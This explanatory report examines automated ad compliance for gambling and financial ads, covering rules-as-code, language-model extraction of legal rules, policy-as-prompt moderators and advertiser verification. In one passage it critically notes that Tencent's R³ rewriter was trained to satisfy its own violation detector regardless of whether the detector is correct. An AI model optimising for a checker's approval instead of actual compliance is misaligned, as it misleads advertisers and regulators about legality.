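| IT-1 | Italy | Games and betting with cash winnings | Any ad in any medium | Deferred-draw national lottery; local prize draw; official safe-gambling logo | Forbid | 14 July 2018 | Decree-law 87/2018, art. 9(1) |
| IT-2 | Italy | Games and betting with cash winnings | Licensed operator gives information on its own gambling site | The information has promotional emphasis | Permit (defeats IT-1) | April 2019 | AGCOM guidelines, Delibera 132/19 |
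| GB-1 | Great Britain | Gambling | Any ad | Operator has a Gambling Commission licence | Forbid | 1 September 2007 | Gambling Act 2005, s. 330 |
| GB-2 | Great Britain | Gambling bonuses | Offer mixes gambling products | Bonus money that the customer may spend on every product | Forbid | 19 January 2026 | Gambling Commission code, provision 5.1.1 |
| GB-3 | Great Britain | Gambling | Strong appeal to under-18s | Placement excludes practically all under-18s | Forbid | 1 October 2022 | CAP Code, rule 16.3.12 |
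| NL-1 | Netherlands | Online gambling | Any ad | Licensed operator; targeted online ad with an opt-out; at least 95% of people reached are 24 or older | Forbid | 1 July 2023 | Decree on untargeted advertising for online gambling |

Suppose the casino offering 20 free spins has British and Dutch licences, and books its ad on a social network in all three countries in December 2026. The ad's picture shows a cartoon pirate. The network's users state their own age. The network forecasts that 96% of the people who see the ad in the Netherlands will be 24 or older, and Dutch users can opt out.

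The program first selects records by country and date, on the assumption that each country's law governs the ads shown there. All six records are in force. If the ad had run a year earlier, the program would have skipped GB-2.

For Milan, IT-1 applies because the casino pays out money, and none of the exceptions fits. IT-2 doesn't permit the ad, because it covers only the operator's own site and this is a paid placement. The program therefore forbids the ad without checking whether its wording is promotional. If the casino put the same sentence on its own Italian page, the program would stop at "promotional emphasis", because AGCOM judges that message by message.

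For Manchester, the licence register settles GB-1. The ad also passes GB-2, once a person or a model has classed free spins as a casino reward. GB-3 depends on whether the pirate strongly appeals to under-18s. The ASA's guidance lists exaggerated cartoon graphics as one warning sign, but no register records whether a character has that appeal. The exception doesn't help either, since the network can't reliably exclude children. The program can therefore return only "forbidden if the pirate strongly appeals to under-18s, otherwise allowed". Some legal programming languages are designed to give conditional answers like this. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes one, s(LAW), which gives several answers depending on how someone resolves an ambiguity.

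For Amsterdam, the ad meets every part of the exception in NL-1, but one part depends on a forecast. The program allows the ad for now and has to run again once the network has data on who saw it.

A blank field can make a simple defeasible program miss a violation if the field is a condition of a prohibition, or block a lawful ad if the field is an exception. If nobody fills in "strong appeal", the program can't prove the condition of GB-3, so it doesn't apply the prohibition and the ad runs. If nobody fills in "deferred-draw lottery" for a lawful Italian lottery ad, the program can't prove the exception and blocks the ad. To avoid both errors, the programmer has to make the program treat "unknown" as a separate value and send those ads to a reviewer.

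The records also need maintenance, and new fields may be harder to fill than old ones. In October 2026, AGCOM proposed that a betting company's ".news" or ".sport" brand should be exempt from the Italian ban only if it runs a real newsroom, according to *AGCOM Consults on Tighter Rules for Betting Infotainment Sites* (Tupikova, 2026). If AGCOM adopts this, IT-1 will need another exception, and a reviewer will have to decide what counts as a real newsroom.

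### When people wrote the code by hand

For most of the history of rules as code, people with legal or logical training wrote the rules by hand. In a study by Cristani and colleagues, fourteen people each coded seven Italian legal texts and needed roughly two hours a page on average. At that rate, one person would need about 480 hours for the Italian criminal code. The coders got about 6% of the test scenarios wrong, but the researchers warn that this figure is probably too low, because the same people coded both the laws and the scenarios.

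Much of the work of writing a law as formal rules goes into definitions. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 definitional rules in DAPRECO, a formal version of the EU's data protection law. An advertising rulebook would similarly have to define "casino product" before it could cover mixed offers.

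Witt and colleagues examined whether different people would produce the same code from the same law. In late 2020, they asked three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together on a larger coding project, to encode the same sections of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, including those for research or study and for news reporting. On average, their basic terms matched in 4.27% of cases, and none of their complete rules matched.

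Before the second week, the three spent two hours agreeing on a shared vocabulary. They then separately encoded different sections of the Act. Agreement on terms rose to 57.64%, but agreement on whole rules reached only 1.01%. The researchers also cleaned up the code, for instance by standardising names and verb tenses, which raised agreement on rules to 16.85% for the first week and 38.72% for the second.

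These figures exaggerate how much the coders disagreed about the law, because the researchers compared the rules as strings of text. One coder wrote a provision on commercial rental as a single rule with the condition "not a computer program". Another wrote a general rule, an exception for computer programs and a ranking between the two. Both versions lead to the same result, but the researchers counted them as different.

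Other differences could change a decision. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into eight. An Australian court had considered research and study separately. There were also factors that someone "shall" consider in judging fair dealing, which two coders recorded as obligations, while the third left the obligation out. The experiment didn't measure how often such choices would have changed a case's outcome.

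A follow-up experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology*, gave people more instruction. Eight students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, learned a fixed procedure for turning sentences into terms and rules. While the researchers monitored them, the groups' rules matched in 86.7% of cases. When they worked independently on other sections, the figure fell to 18.05%, or 37.5% counting rules that differed only in wording as matches. The students were not native English speakers, and some misunderstood the provisions. Training evidently helps, but the researchers' supervision may explain some of the agreement in the monitored sessions.

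Cristani and colleagues found a disagreement about the verdict itself, which no naming convention would have settled. Their coders considered a man who poisons his brother after years of abuse. Poison and premeditation are both aggravating circumstances, so most of the case leads to life imprisonment. But one coder argued that the abuse amounted to provocation, which counts in the killer's favour.

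All of this supports treating coding the law as legal interpretation. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (2024) that researchers increasingly question the older idea that law can be translated literally into code. Witt and colleagues point out that in Australia only a court can settle what a statute means, and courts can't advise coders in advance.

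### De Jure: language models as the coders

Language models can now do much of the drafting. Guliani, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *De Jure*, describe a system from the investment company Vanguard that extracts structured rules from regulations without human annotation. It works in four steps:

1. Software converts the document into clean text, splits it into sections and gives each one a digital fingerprint, so that users can trace every rule to its source.
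2. A language model extracts the section's details, its definitions and its rules. Each rule gets fields for the action, its object, the method, conditions, constraints, exceptions, penalties, purpose and the original wording.
3. A second model scores the result on 19 criteria and explains each score. Six criteria concern the section's details, five the definitions and eight the rules.
4. If the average score for one of these parts is below 90%, the first model tries again with the criticism in front of it. It gets up to three attempts, and the system keeps the best version. It repairs definitions before it turns to the rules that depend on them.

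The researchers tested the system on the US Investment Advisers Act, the privacy rule of the US health law HIPAA, and the EU's AI Act. On the Investment Advisers Act, four extraction models averaged between 4.74 and 4.85 out of 5. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, came within 0.04 points of the best one, GPT-5-mini. Scores were slightly lower for HIPAA (4.76) and the AI Act (4.71), whose text is less regular. The individual rules, with their conditions and exceptions, generally scored lower than the section details.

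The team also compared De Jure with an earlier extraction system. A model answered 100 questions about HIPAA using rules from one system or the other, and a second model judged the answers. The second model chose the De Jure answer in 73.8% of comparisons when the answering model was given one rule, and in 84% when it was given ten.

These scores are a second model's ratings of the extraction, so they do not show whether a lawyer would accept it. The same model graded the final rules and wrote the criticism used to repair them, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model's grading. The researchers used no human answer key, and none of the three texts is an advertising law.

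The paper's example of a successful repair shows the problem. A HIPAA section lets organisations use "any security measures" that reasonably implement the standards, but they "must take into account" their size, technical systems and costs. The first extraction labelled this a "clarification", and the judge gave it 55%. The second labelled it "definition-application" and passed with 90%. Neither label records that the passage combines a permission with an obligation. According to the paper, confusing the two silently reverses what a rule requires.

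The extracted rules also aren't executable yet. One of the "conditions" in the HIPAA example is "costs of security measures", which a computer can't test. For an ad platform, a system like De Jure could produce a first draft of the six gambling records, with the original wording attached. Someone would still have to decide what each field means and where its value comes from. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposes a sensible division of labour, in which language models translate the law, formal systems check the translation and humans decide the disputed points.

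### Does the judgement just move into a field?

Critics of formal rules can point to GB-3. The program forbids the ad if `strongAppeal` is true, but the legal difficulty lies entirely in deciding whether it is true. On this view, the formal rule only moves an open-textured term into an input field, and a reviewer or a language model still has to judge whether the term applies.

Supporters can accept this description and still defend the method. Simpson and colleagues say that formal rules move uncertainty into the written specification, where people can examine it, but don't remove it. Witt and colleagues had their coders mark vague terms with an asterisk and a note that human interpretation was necessary. They considered this solution crude, but it at least showed the next person where judgement was needed.

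In the casino example, the Italian decision needs no judgement about tone or children, so the platform can make it with little effort. In Britain, the reviewer answers one question about the pirate instead of checking the whole ad against British law. The platform can store the answer with a reason and measure how often reviewers disagree on it. If the ASA later rules on a similar cartoon, the platform can find and re-review the ads that depended on the same answer. When a model or a person gives one verdict on the whole ad, it is much harder to tell which part of the reasoning to correct.

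The defence is weaker where the judgement makes up almost the whole rule. A British financial promotion must be fair, clear and not misleading. A field called `misleading` would isolate that question but not narrow it. Splitting it into smaller fields, such as hidden fees or exaggerated returns, would help with common cases but miss an ad whose statements are each true but create a false overall impression. The ASA's requirement to follow the spirit as well as the letter of the gambling rules exists partly for such cases. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, similarly warns against reducing legal rules to technical instructions for compliance.

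A coder also cannot assume that a precise rule will stay precise. Italy's penalty for illegal gambling ads used to be a simple formula, 20% of the ad's value or €50,000 per violation, whichever was higher. Under that formula, AGCOM fined a man €157,000 for promoting gambling on two YouTube channels and one Twitch channel, though he had earned about €1,000 from Twitch and nothing from YouTube. The administrative court that heard his appeal considered the wording too clear to allow any reduction, so it referred the question to Italy's Constitutional Court, the Corte costituzionale (2026).

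In October 2026, the Constitutional Court ruled against the fixed minimum penalty of €50,000. Help Consumatori's *Gioco d'azzardo, Codici* reports that the ban itself stands, but Studio Cataldi's *Gioco d'azzardo, la sanzione di 50mila euro è sproporzionata* explains that it must now be possible to reduce the penalty when it is manifestly disproportionate. A programmer could have written the old penalty in one line of code, but the new rule also needs a person to judge whether the amount is manifestly disproportionate and enter the answer.

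## The case for giving the written rules to a language model

A formal rule can isolate the question of whether an ad is misleading, but someone still has to answer it. Supporters of policy-as-prompt give that job to a language model. They argue that a model prompted with the platform's written policy can apply a term such as "misleading" to wording nobody foresaw, much as a trained reviewer would.

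They also expect the system to change as soon as a policy writer edits the text in the prompt. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026), a study from Meta, says that a policy change in a conventional classifier typically takes weeks of collecting data, labelling it and retraining. Google made 35 policy updates in one year, about one every ten days, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. A platform that had to retrain its classifiers each time could easily still be working on one change when the next took effect.

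### From labelled examples to written instructions

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, compares the two approaches. In the older one, policy experts write guidelines, people use them to label many examples, and a classifier is trained on those labels without being given the policy. If a few people misread the policy, the other labels tend to compensate. In policy-as-prompt, the model receives the policy itself, sometimes with a few examples of violations and acceptable content. There is no large set of labels, so the prompt has to convey everything the policy means.

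Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's wording affects a model's accuracy, using 2,115 playlist requests that users of a music platform had typed and moderators had labelled. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating". The researchers rewrote the policy in several styles. A version with bullet points and sections gave the most accurate results, and a wordy version gave the least accurate. Accuracy also changed when they supplied the policy as XML, YAML or JSON instead of plain text.

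Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some requests. On an ad platform, tidying up a policy's punctuation could therefore make the system reject ads it had approved the day before, and this could go unnoticed if overall accuracy stayed the same.

Adding facts and examples to the policy raised average accuracy, although some categories gained more than others, so longer prompts were not worse in themselves. GPT-4o-mini is far behind the models of late 2026, which may well be less sensitive to layout. A platform would have to measure that sensitivity for each model it uses.

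Palla and colleagues also worry that if models follow simple rules more reliably, policy writers may start to write simple rules even where they fit the purpose badly. A British gambling policy might then forbid cartoon characters instead of "strong appeal" to under-18s. That rule would be easier to apply, but it would miss the footballers in the Ladbrokes tweet.

When a decision is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the error came from the policy text, the model's interpretation of it, or some interaction between the two. The researchers recommend testing each prompt in several formats, keeping a library of difficult cases, and recording every change to a prompt with the reason for it. The record should also include the model's version, because a model can change while keeping its name, as Claude did in the tests by Simpson and colleagues.

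### How Google made it affordable

In 2024, running a language model on every ad was too expensive even for Google. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company reviewed 400 million ad images from a 30-day period by showing the model fewer than one in a thousand.

The system first selected images that resembled known violations, images from accounts with past violations and, in some cases, images to which an older, cheaper classifier gave a high score. It then discarded duplicates, inactive ads and images that already had a label, and drew a varied sample from the rest. That left about 400,000 images for the language model, which answered questions such as whether the image contained sexually suggestive content. Finally, the system copied the model's labels to near-identical images, which doubled the number of ads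 it labelled as violations.

This process found roughly twice as many violations as an older model that didn't use a language model, and with better precision. It helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that violated the policy restricting nudity and other sexual content.

The system still needed labelled data. Policy experts tested their questions on a small labelled set and kept the best one. Engineers then used labelled examples to train a "soft prompt", a sequence of numbers that steers the model towards the correct answers. Nobody can read a soft prompt, so a policy writer could edit only part of the model's instructions.

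Copying a verdict across similar pictures works well for nudity but is riskier under advertising law, where a small difference can decide the case. The orange drink's vitamin claim depended on the pack in the picture, and the approval for the bond ad covered only one rate of return. A platform could group only ads that match in country, price and similar details, but it would then have more groups and more reviews to pay for.

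### What Google reports for 2025

Google has since rebuilt its ad review around its Gemini models. Keerat Sharma, who runs ads safety at the company, described the change at a briefing that Mir covers in *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025*. Checking a new ad used to take many seconds or even minutes. For responsive search ads, Google's most common text format, it now takes milliseconds, so the advertiser can learn of a violation while still writing the ad. According to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, the system was reviewing most of these ads instantly by the end of 2025, and the company planned to extend this to more formats in 2026.

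The results are hard to attribute to Gemini reading the policy, because neither account explains whether it receives the policy as text, and the system also uses the account's age, its history and the behaviour of the people who manage it. Search Engine Journal's *Google Ads Using New AI Model To Catch Fraudulent Advertisers* describes ALF, another model Google has deployed, which looks for policy violations by advertisers and reached 99.8% precision on certain policies.

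Of the 8.3 billion ads that Google reports blocking or removing, it says it stopped over 99% before anyone saw them. This is Google's best-known figure, but it is not recall, because it excludes violations that Google never found. Google also reports 80% fewer incorrect suspensions of advertisers, but it gives no starting number, and the figure doesn't measure wrongly rejected ads. The volumes are still large. In 2025, Google blocked or removed more than 327 million ads under its financial services policy, 270 million under its gambling policy, 87 million under its healthcare policy and 20 million under its alcohol policy, with some ads counted under more than one.

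Outsiders have found violations that Google missed. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported* describes AdLens, a system that researchers at New York University and Radboud University built to search Google's public ad archive. They collected about 188,000 ads for software and related products, and looked for fake virus warnings, false promises and ads that hide who is behind them. As in Google's 2024 system, a similarity search that takes little compute picked out likely violations. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, then separately classified each ad, and a third, Gemma 4, resolved their disagreements, according to Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*.

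AdLens found 238 ads with invented threats, 3,346 with false claims and 258 with a hidden purpose or advertiser. Together, these ads had well over 100 million views in Europe. Running the language models took less than 12 hours on a graphics processor that cost $1.57 an hour, or under $19 in all. At that price, a regulator or a newspaper could run its own checks.

The researchers reached these verdicts themselves. Antipov reports that the team complained to Google about more than 20 of the ads and that Google found no violation in most of them. Google's reviewers may have missed some violations and may have interpreted the policy differently in other cases. Some of the ads that Google agreed were violations were still visible a week later.

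### When a prompt is not enough

Meta's study is the most direct test of whether a platform can write down its policy and skip the training. Ahmed and colleagues divide the work between two models. The first writes a 200- to 400-word summary of the ad and another of the page it leads to. The second uses only these summaries and the policy to decide whether the ad is misleading. Both models can also learn from examples. The first is rewarded when its summaries lead the second to the right verdict, and the second then trains on the improved summaries.

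The researchers tested this on about 2,000 ads that specialists had labelled, and weighted the results to reflect how common each kind of ad is. For comparison, they gave a single model the ad and the written policy, without any training.

| Method | Legitimate ads passed | Misleading ads caught |
|---|---|---|
| One model with the policy in its prompt | 52.4% | 96.7% |
| Two models, no training | 51.7% | 97.8% |
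| One model, conventional training | 73.9% | 93.4% |
| Two models, three rounds of training | 80.5% | 93.3% |
| The same, without any real misleading ads in training | 78.0% | 93.6% |

With only a prompt, the system would have blocked almost half of the legitimate ads. Training cut this to about a fifth but doubled the share of misleading ads that got through, from 3.3% to 6.7%. *ARGUS* (2026), which presents another ad review system, found a similar pattern in GPT-4o and the large open model Qwen3-235B. On newly introduced policies, both models caught many violations but flagged too many acceptable ads. A much smaller model trained for the task exceeded their precision by more than 30%.

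The last row of Meta's table is more encouraging for those who want to change a policy quickly. For that version, a model wrote misleading variants of legitimate ads' summaries, and these replaced real violations in training. A platform could therefore train a model for a new policy before it had caught anyone breaking it, though it would still have to do the training.

The test also defined "misleading" much more narrowly than the law does. Under the prompt's definition, an ad was misleading only if its landing page was unrelated to what the ad promised. An ad that falsely promised 9% a year on a bond would pass if its landing page repeated the promise. British law would treat both the ad and the page as misleading.

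### BLM-Guard: turning policy into a training reward

BLM-Guard, which Yang and colleagues built at Kuaishou, incorporates the policy into its training. A large model first writes worked examples in which it describes selected frames and the transcript of an ad, looks for possible violations, analyses their causes and reaches a verdict. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then learns to imitate these examples. This stage also pushes the smaller model's reasoning towards words from the correct violation category, such as "false marketing".

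The smaller model then improves through reinforcement learning. It writes several answers about the same ad, each answer gets a score, and the training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The score is a sum of three parts:

*r* = *r*(rule) + *r*(format) + *r*(critique)

Suppose an ad exaggerates how much money viewers can earn, and its correct labels are the scenario "false marketing" and the violation type "income exaggeration". The rule part is 1 if the model names both, 0.5 if it gets only the scenario right, and 0 if it gets the scenario wrong. The format part is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the required places, and 0 otherwise.

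For the critique part, another model receives the reasoning, the correct labels and the platform's moderation guidelines. It writes weighted principles for judging this answer, such as whether the reasoning identifies the cause of the risk, and scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each. The text of the policy influences the training most directly at this step.

With the critique, the model named both the scenario and the violation type correctly for 91.4% of the ads, compared with 80.1% without it. With the push towards policy words, 5,000 worked examples gave almost the same accuracy (78.3%) as 13,000 without it (79.3%).

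The dataset consists of real ads from a short-video platform. They run 5 to 45 seconds and promote online shops, health products, education and lifestyle services. Professional moderators had reviewed some of them, and others had triggered the platform's existing rules. The compliant examples were popular ads with few complaints, which is weak evidence of legality, since viewers rarely complain that a legally required warning is missing. The labels cover seven risk scenarios, each with several types of violation, and three levels of severity.

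Yang and colleagues compared BLM-Guard with eight open models, two of them designed for safety checks. The best of these got both labels right for 70.1% of the ads. On the simpler task of separating risky ads from harmless ones, BLM-Guard had 97.6% precision and 96.2% recall, compared with 76.9% and 83.5% for the strongest competitor, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The competitors apparently had no training on Kuaishou's categories, so much of the gap may exist because BLM-Guard had learned one company's labels.

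In the same table, however, BLM-Guard recognised only 78.1% of the harmless ads as harmless, a lower share than five of its eight competitors did. If that figure is right, the system would block more than a fifth of harmless ads. But the table also gives an accuracy of 98.6% for ads with no risk, which is hard to reconcile with the 78.1%. A platform would want to resolve the discrepancy before using the system, because most of the ads it receives are probably harmless.

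BLM-Guard also lacks some of the flexibility that makes policy-as-prompt attractive. To change what the model has learned, Kuaishou has to revise the labels or the guidelines and train it again, rather than just edit a paragraph.

### Rewriting rejected ads

A system that can recognise a violation might also be able to repair it. *R³* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Tencent that rewrites the spoken and written text of rejected video ads. It replaces the offending sentences, records the new ones in an imitation of the original speaker's voice and adds new subtitles. The researchers tested it on claims with statistics, absolute claims ("essential for every woman"), superlatives ("No.1") and misleading exaggeration.

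In a test on about 1,000 ads, 81.0% of the rewrites by Tencent's system were compliant and coherent, compared with 74.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 22.7% for the untrained model it was built on. In a three-day trial on a live platform, advertisers adopted the system's rewrites 21% more often than those from a simpler version.

"Compliant" here means that Tencent's own violation detector accepted the text. The same detector supplied the reward during training, so the system learned to produce text that the detector accepts, whether or not the detector is right. No one checks whether the original claim was true. One sample violation says that a course "has successfully helped 5,000 students pass the exam". In the United States, an advertiser with good evidence could normally keep that sentence, so rewriting it would remove a lawful and useful fact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that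 new rules may require new data and further training.

### Open models that accept any policy

Most of these systems belong to one company, but a smaller advertising network can download a model that accepts a policy when it is used. The best known is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025 in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters. *AprielGuard* (2025) explains that this model has no default policy and that the user supplies the categories, definitions and thresholds. The model's test results therefore depend partly on who writes the policy.

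*FinVault* (2026), a test of AI agents in finance, gave the smaller version of the model a written policy on six risks, including fraud and unauthorised transactions. For each case, the model produced its reasoning, a verdict of safe or unsafe, and a list of the rules broken. On an ad platform, advertisers could use such a list to see what to correct, provided that the rules listed are the real grounds for the verdict.

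Older safety models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma use categories that their developers chose in advance. *RePolicy* (2026) contrasts them with DynaGuard, which enforces rules written by the user and has a version with only 4 billion parameters. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) offers another open model with configurable policies. gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text, so someone has to transcribe and describe a video ad before the model can check it. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) cites both gpt-oss-safeguard and SingGuard, a more recent model that adapts to a given policy and also handles images.

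Open models solve one record-keeping problem. A platform that has downloaded a model can keep that version for as long as it likes and rerun an old decision if an advertiser or a court challenges it.

Developers designed most of these models to check chatbots and AI agents, and their test policies reflect this. A sample policy in *CourtGuard* (2026) forbids investment advice that claims certainty, but allows content with clear disclaimers. Under that policy, the offer of £20 in bitcoin that British rules ban could pass if it carried a risk warning. The advertising network has to add the British rule to the policy, and a model's performance on chatbot safety gives little indication of how well the model will apply that rule.

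### A prompt for a British crypto ad

Suppose a crypto exchange submits an ad for British users that reads "Bitcoin is up 12% this month. Start today with no fees", with the risk warning in small grey letters underneath. The platform could ask a model whether the ad complies with British law, but a single yes or no would be hard to check. A better prompt divides the law into separate questions:

```
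Country: United Kingdom        Date: {date}
Rules: {current text of the rules on crypto promotions}
Required warning: {full version} {short version and when it is allowed}
Ad: {text, images, transcript, format}
Landing page: {text, images}

Answer each question with YES, NO or CANNOT TELL.
Quote the words, or describe the image, that support your answer.
Use only the material above.

1. Does the ad promote buying or investing in cryptoassets?
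2. May this advertiser lawfully communicate the ad?
3. Does the ad contain the required warning?
4. Is the warning prominent?
5. Is there a bonus for joining or for referring a friend?
6. Does the landing page contradict anything in the ad?
7. Is the overall impression fair, clear and not misleading?
```

The model can answer question 1 from the ad and question 3 by comparing the ad with the wording in the prompt. To answer question 4, the model needs the picture as it will appear on the user's screen. If it received only a summary like those Meta's system produces, it would have to rely on the summary mentioning the grey letters.

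The correct answer to question 2 is "cannot tell". The platform has to find the answer in the FCA's register or in an approving firm's records. Without the instruction to use only the supplied material, a model might answer from training data collected when a well-known exchange was registered.

Questions 5 and 6 depend on how much of the website the platform collects. A bonus might not appear until a customer has opened an account. If the landing page lists a trading fee of 1.5%, the model can flag the contradiction with "no fees".

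Question 7 requires both facts and judgement. Price data can confirm an ad's claim that bitcoin rose 12% this month, but the claim could still mislead if bitcoin had fallen 40% over the year. A model can detect the flattering choice of period only if it has the longer price history, and someone still has to decide whether that choice makes the ad unfair.

Ordinary code can then combine the answers. It rejects the ad if the answer to question 5 is yes, fetches the register entry for question 2, and sends the answer to question 7 to a reviewer if it is uncertain. The language model would supply the inputs that the formal rules could not. If the required warning changes, the platform replaces the text in the prompt, but given the results of Palla and colleagues, it should also rerun its test cases.

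### One company's policy at a time

Google's 2024 account covers a single policy on sexual content. Kuaishou, Tencent and Meta each tested their systems on the rules or labels of one platform. The British regulator's alcohol trial came closer to testing legal rules, but it used only one country's code. These results provide little evidence on whether a model can keep several legal systems apart.

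A suitable test would be to show a model the casino ad with 20 free spins three times, once each with the British, Dutch and Italian rules. The verdict should change with the rules, and for the right reason. Lawyers in each country would have to supply the correct answers, which would be expensive, and they would not always agree.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their design could serve many languages at once, because the first model can summarise every ad in a common language before the second applies the policy. A platform would then not need to collect labels in each language. But some national rules depend on exact wording. The first model might summarise both "boosts your immune system" and "contributes to the normal function of the immune system" as a claim that a drink is good for immunity, and the second model could no longer distinguish the forbidden claim from the authorised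 one.

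## The case for checking the advertiser instead of the ad

A language model can't tell from a British crypto ad whether the exchange may lawfully advertise, so the platform has to look that up. Supporters of advertiser verification want ad review to rely much more on lookups like this. Many advertising laws depend on who is advertising, so a platform could check a company's identity and licence before any of its ads run, without interpreting the ads. In The Irish Times' *EU could crack down on fake digital ads by forcing online platforms* (2025), one supporter called such checks a "simple, practical solution" that would keep huge numbers of fake ads from appearing.

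One check of an advertiser can cover thousands of its ads. It is also harder to evade than a check on wording, because a fraudster can rewrite a rejected ad in seconds but can't easily obtain a gambling licence. The *Digital Services Act study on financial scams on online platforms*, carried out by two consultancies and published by the European Commission in October 2026, describes identity checks on business customers as "the first line of defence" against such scams.

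### How Google certifies gambling advertisers

Google accepts online gambling ads only in countries on its own list. Google's *Gambling application* tells advertisers that if a country isn't on the form, they can't advertise online gambling there. In the listed countries, they need a certificate. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Gambling Certification Applications & Standards Update On 8/26* (2026) quotes the standard that has applied to new applicants since 26 August 2026. The casino offering 20 free spins, which has British and Dutch licences, would go through these steps:

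1. **Country.** The casino files one application for the UK and another for the Netherlands. It has no way to apply for Italy, where Google accepts only certain state lotteries.
2. **Licence.** It supplies evidence of a valid local licence for each country. The regulator's own records must also be up to date. A casino that has changed its name or web address without telling the regulator may therefore face delays, as PPC Land's *Google blocks mixed gambling accounts and forces one application per country* (2026) points out.
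3. **Ownership.** If the link between the advertiser and the licence holder is unclear, the casino submits documents explaining how the advertiser, the licence holder and the website are related. It must own the web domain, and the site can't be on a free hosting platform.
4. **Website.** The site must show an age warning, help for addiction, the terms and conditions, and a footer with the licence holder's name and licence number. If the casino advertises an app, its website and the app store page must link to each other. A fraudster can copy a licence number into a footer, but can't make the real casino's website link to a fake app.
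5. **Account history.** Since 23 March 2026, accounts have also had to show what Google's *Update to Gambling and Games Policy* (2026) calls "good policy health". On 14 September, Google extended the March requirements to every category in its gambling and games policy, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Expands Alcohol, Gambling & Games Policy* (2026).

Once the casino has its certificates, a system can decide whether the casino may advertise by checking whether the ad promotes gambling, which countries it targets and whether the account has a certificate for each of them. It doesn't have to assess whether the cartoon pirate appeals to children. The casino must apply again after any material change to its details, or Google may suspend the account. Google's announcement doesn't define "material", so the casino has to judge which changes count.

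### How Google and Meta verify financial advertisers

British law restricts who may communicate or approve a financial promotion, and Google's verification follows that rule fairly closely. Under Google's *Financial Services Verification*, a company that wants to show financial ads in the UK must prove that the FCA has authorised it or that it qualifies for an exemption. The requirement also covers any ad shown to British users who appear to be looking for financial services, so the check depends less on recognising a financial ad. A fake news story about a celebrity's investments may not look like a financial ad, but its advertiser still needs verification to reach people searching for somewhere to put their savings.

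An authorised firm links its FCA entry to its Google Ads account. In its 2024 instructions, Google also asks for a contact with a matching email domain, which makes it harder for a fraudster to use a real firm's name and registration number. An outside company, G2 Risk Solutions, verifies advertisers free of charge. Businesses such as search engines and law firms, and financial companies that don't legally need a licence, can get an exemption but have to apply for it.

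In other countries, the advertiser must show a licence from the national regulator or prove that it is exempt. PPC Land's *Google expands financial ad verification to 24 EU and EEA countries* lists eleven countries, including Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden, where enforcement was due to begin on 23 July 2026. Advertisers there had 30 days to complete verification before Google restricted their financial ads.

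Meta requires prior written permission for gambling ads. Its checks on financial advertisers covered less of Europe than Google's. In December 2025, Pulse-Z, a European journalism project, reported that Meta required verification in the UK, India and Australia but not in the EU.

### What happened to unlawful ads

There is little published evidence on the results of verifying advertisers. Google reported a "pronounced decline in reports of ads promoting financial scams" after verification began in the UK, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Verification Program For Financial Services Ads*, but gave no figure with this statement. Reports would also fall if scammers disguised their ads better, so the decline is only indirect evidence that there were fewer scams.

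Ireland's experience suggests that the public can benefit less from advertiser verification than one platform's results would indicate. Google introduced verification for financial advertisers there in 2024. According to Pulse-Z, scams then fell on Google but surged on Facebook. If the same scammers moved to Facebook, Google's users were safer, but the Irish public overall may have gained little.

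Consumer groups in 13 countries collected evidence for BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* between December 2025 and March 2026 and found that financial scams were still widespread on Meta, TikTok and Google. This is weak evidence against verification, because the groups finished before Google extended its checks to the eleven countries in July.

PPC Land notes that Google published its new gambling standard without data on rejected applications or the number of certified advertisers. More broadly, the European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, had so far failed to make it clearer how well large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

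Google's gradual expansion of advertiser verification would allow a better test. Researchers could count scam ads on several platforms before and after verification starts in one country, and compare the change with that in a country where verification policy stayed the same. Including several platforms would show whether the scams had disappeared or moved to another platform.

### Unlicensed gambling ads that still appear

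The Commission's October scams study also covers gambling. Tupikova (2026) reports in *EU Scams Study Says Ad Systems Can Reach Unlicensed Gambling* that the study warns platforms' ad systems may let unlicensed operators advertise without any licence check. Cistelican (2026) adds in *Țepe luate de cei care joacă Online la cazinouri* that it describes fraudulent betting services, misleading promotions and false expectations about winnings and payouts. The warning concerns a weakness in how the ad systems work, and the study does not evaluate whether any large platform has complied with the DSA.

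Google has removed a licence check from one of its sales channels. In July 2026, it told website owners that it would stop certifying gambling advertisers that use Authorized Buyers, a marketplace where outside ad-buying companies bid for space on websites and apps. PPC Land's *Google drops certification for gambling ads in 37 markets on Authorized Buyers* reports that the change was due on 10 August and covers the UK and the Netherlands. Local law still applies, as does Google's ban on targeting minors. But a casino would need Google's certificate to buy an ad through Google Ads, yet could buy the same ad through Authorized Buyers without one. Website owners can block gambling ads, although Google warns in its guide that this can reduce their earnings.

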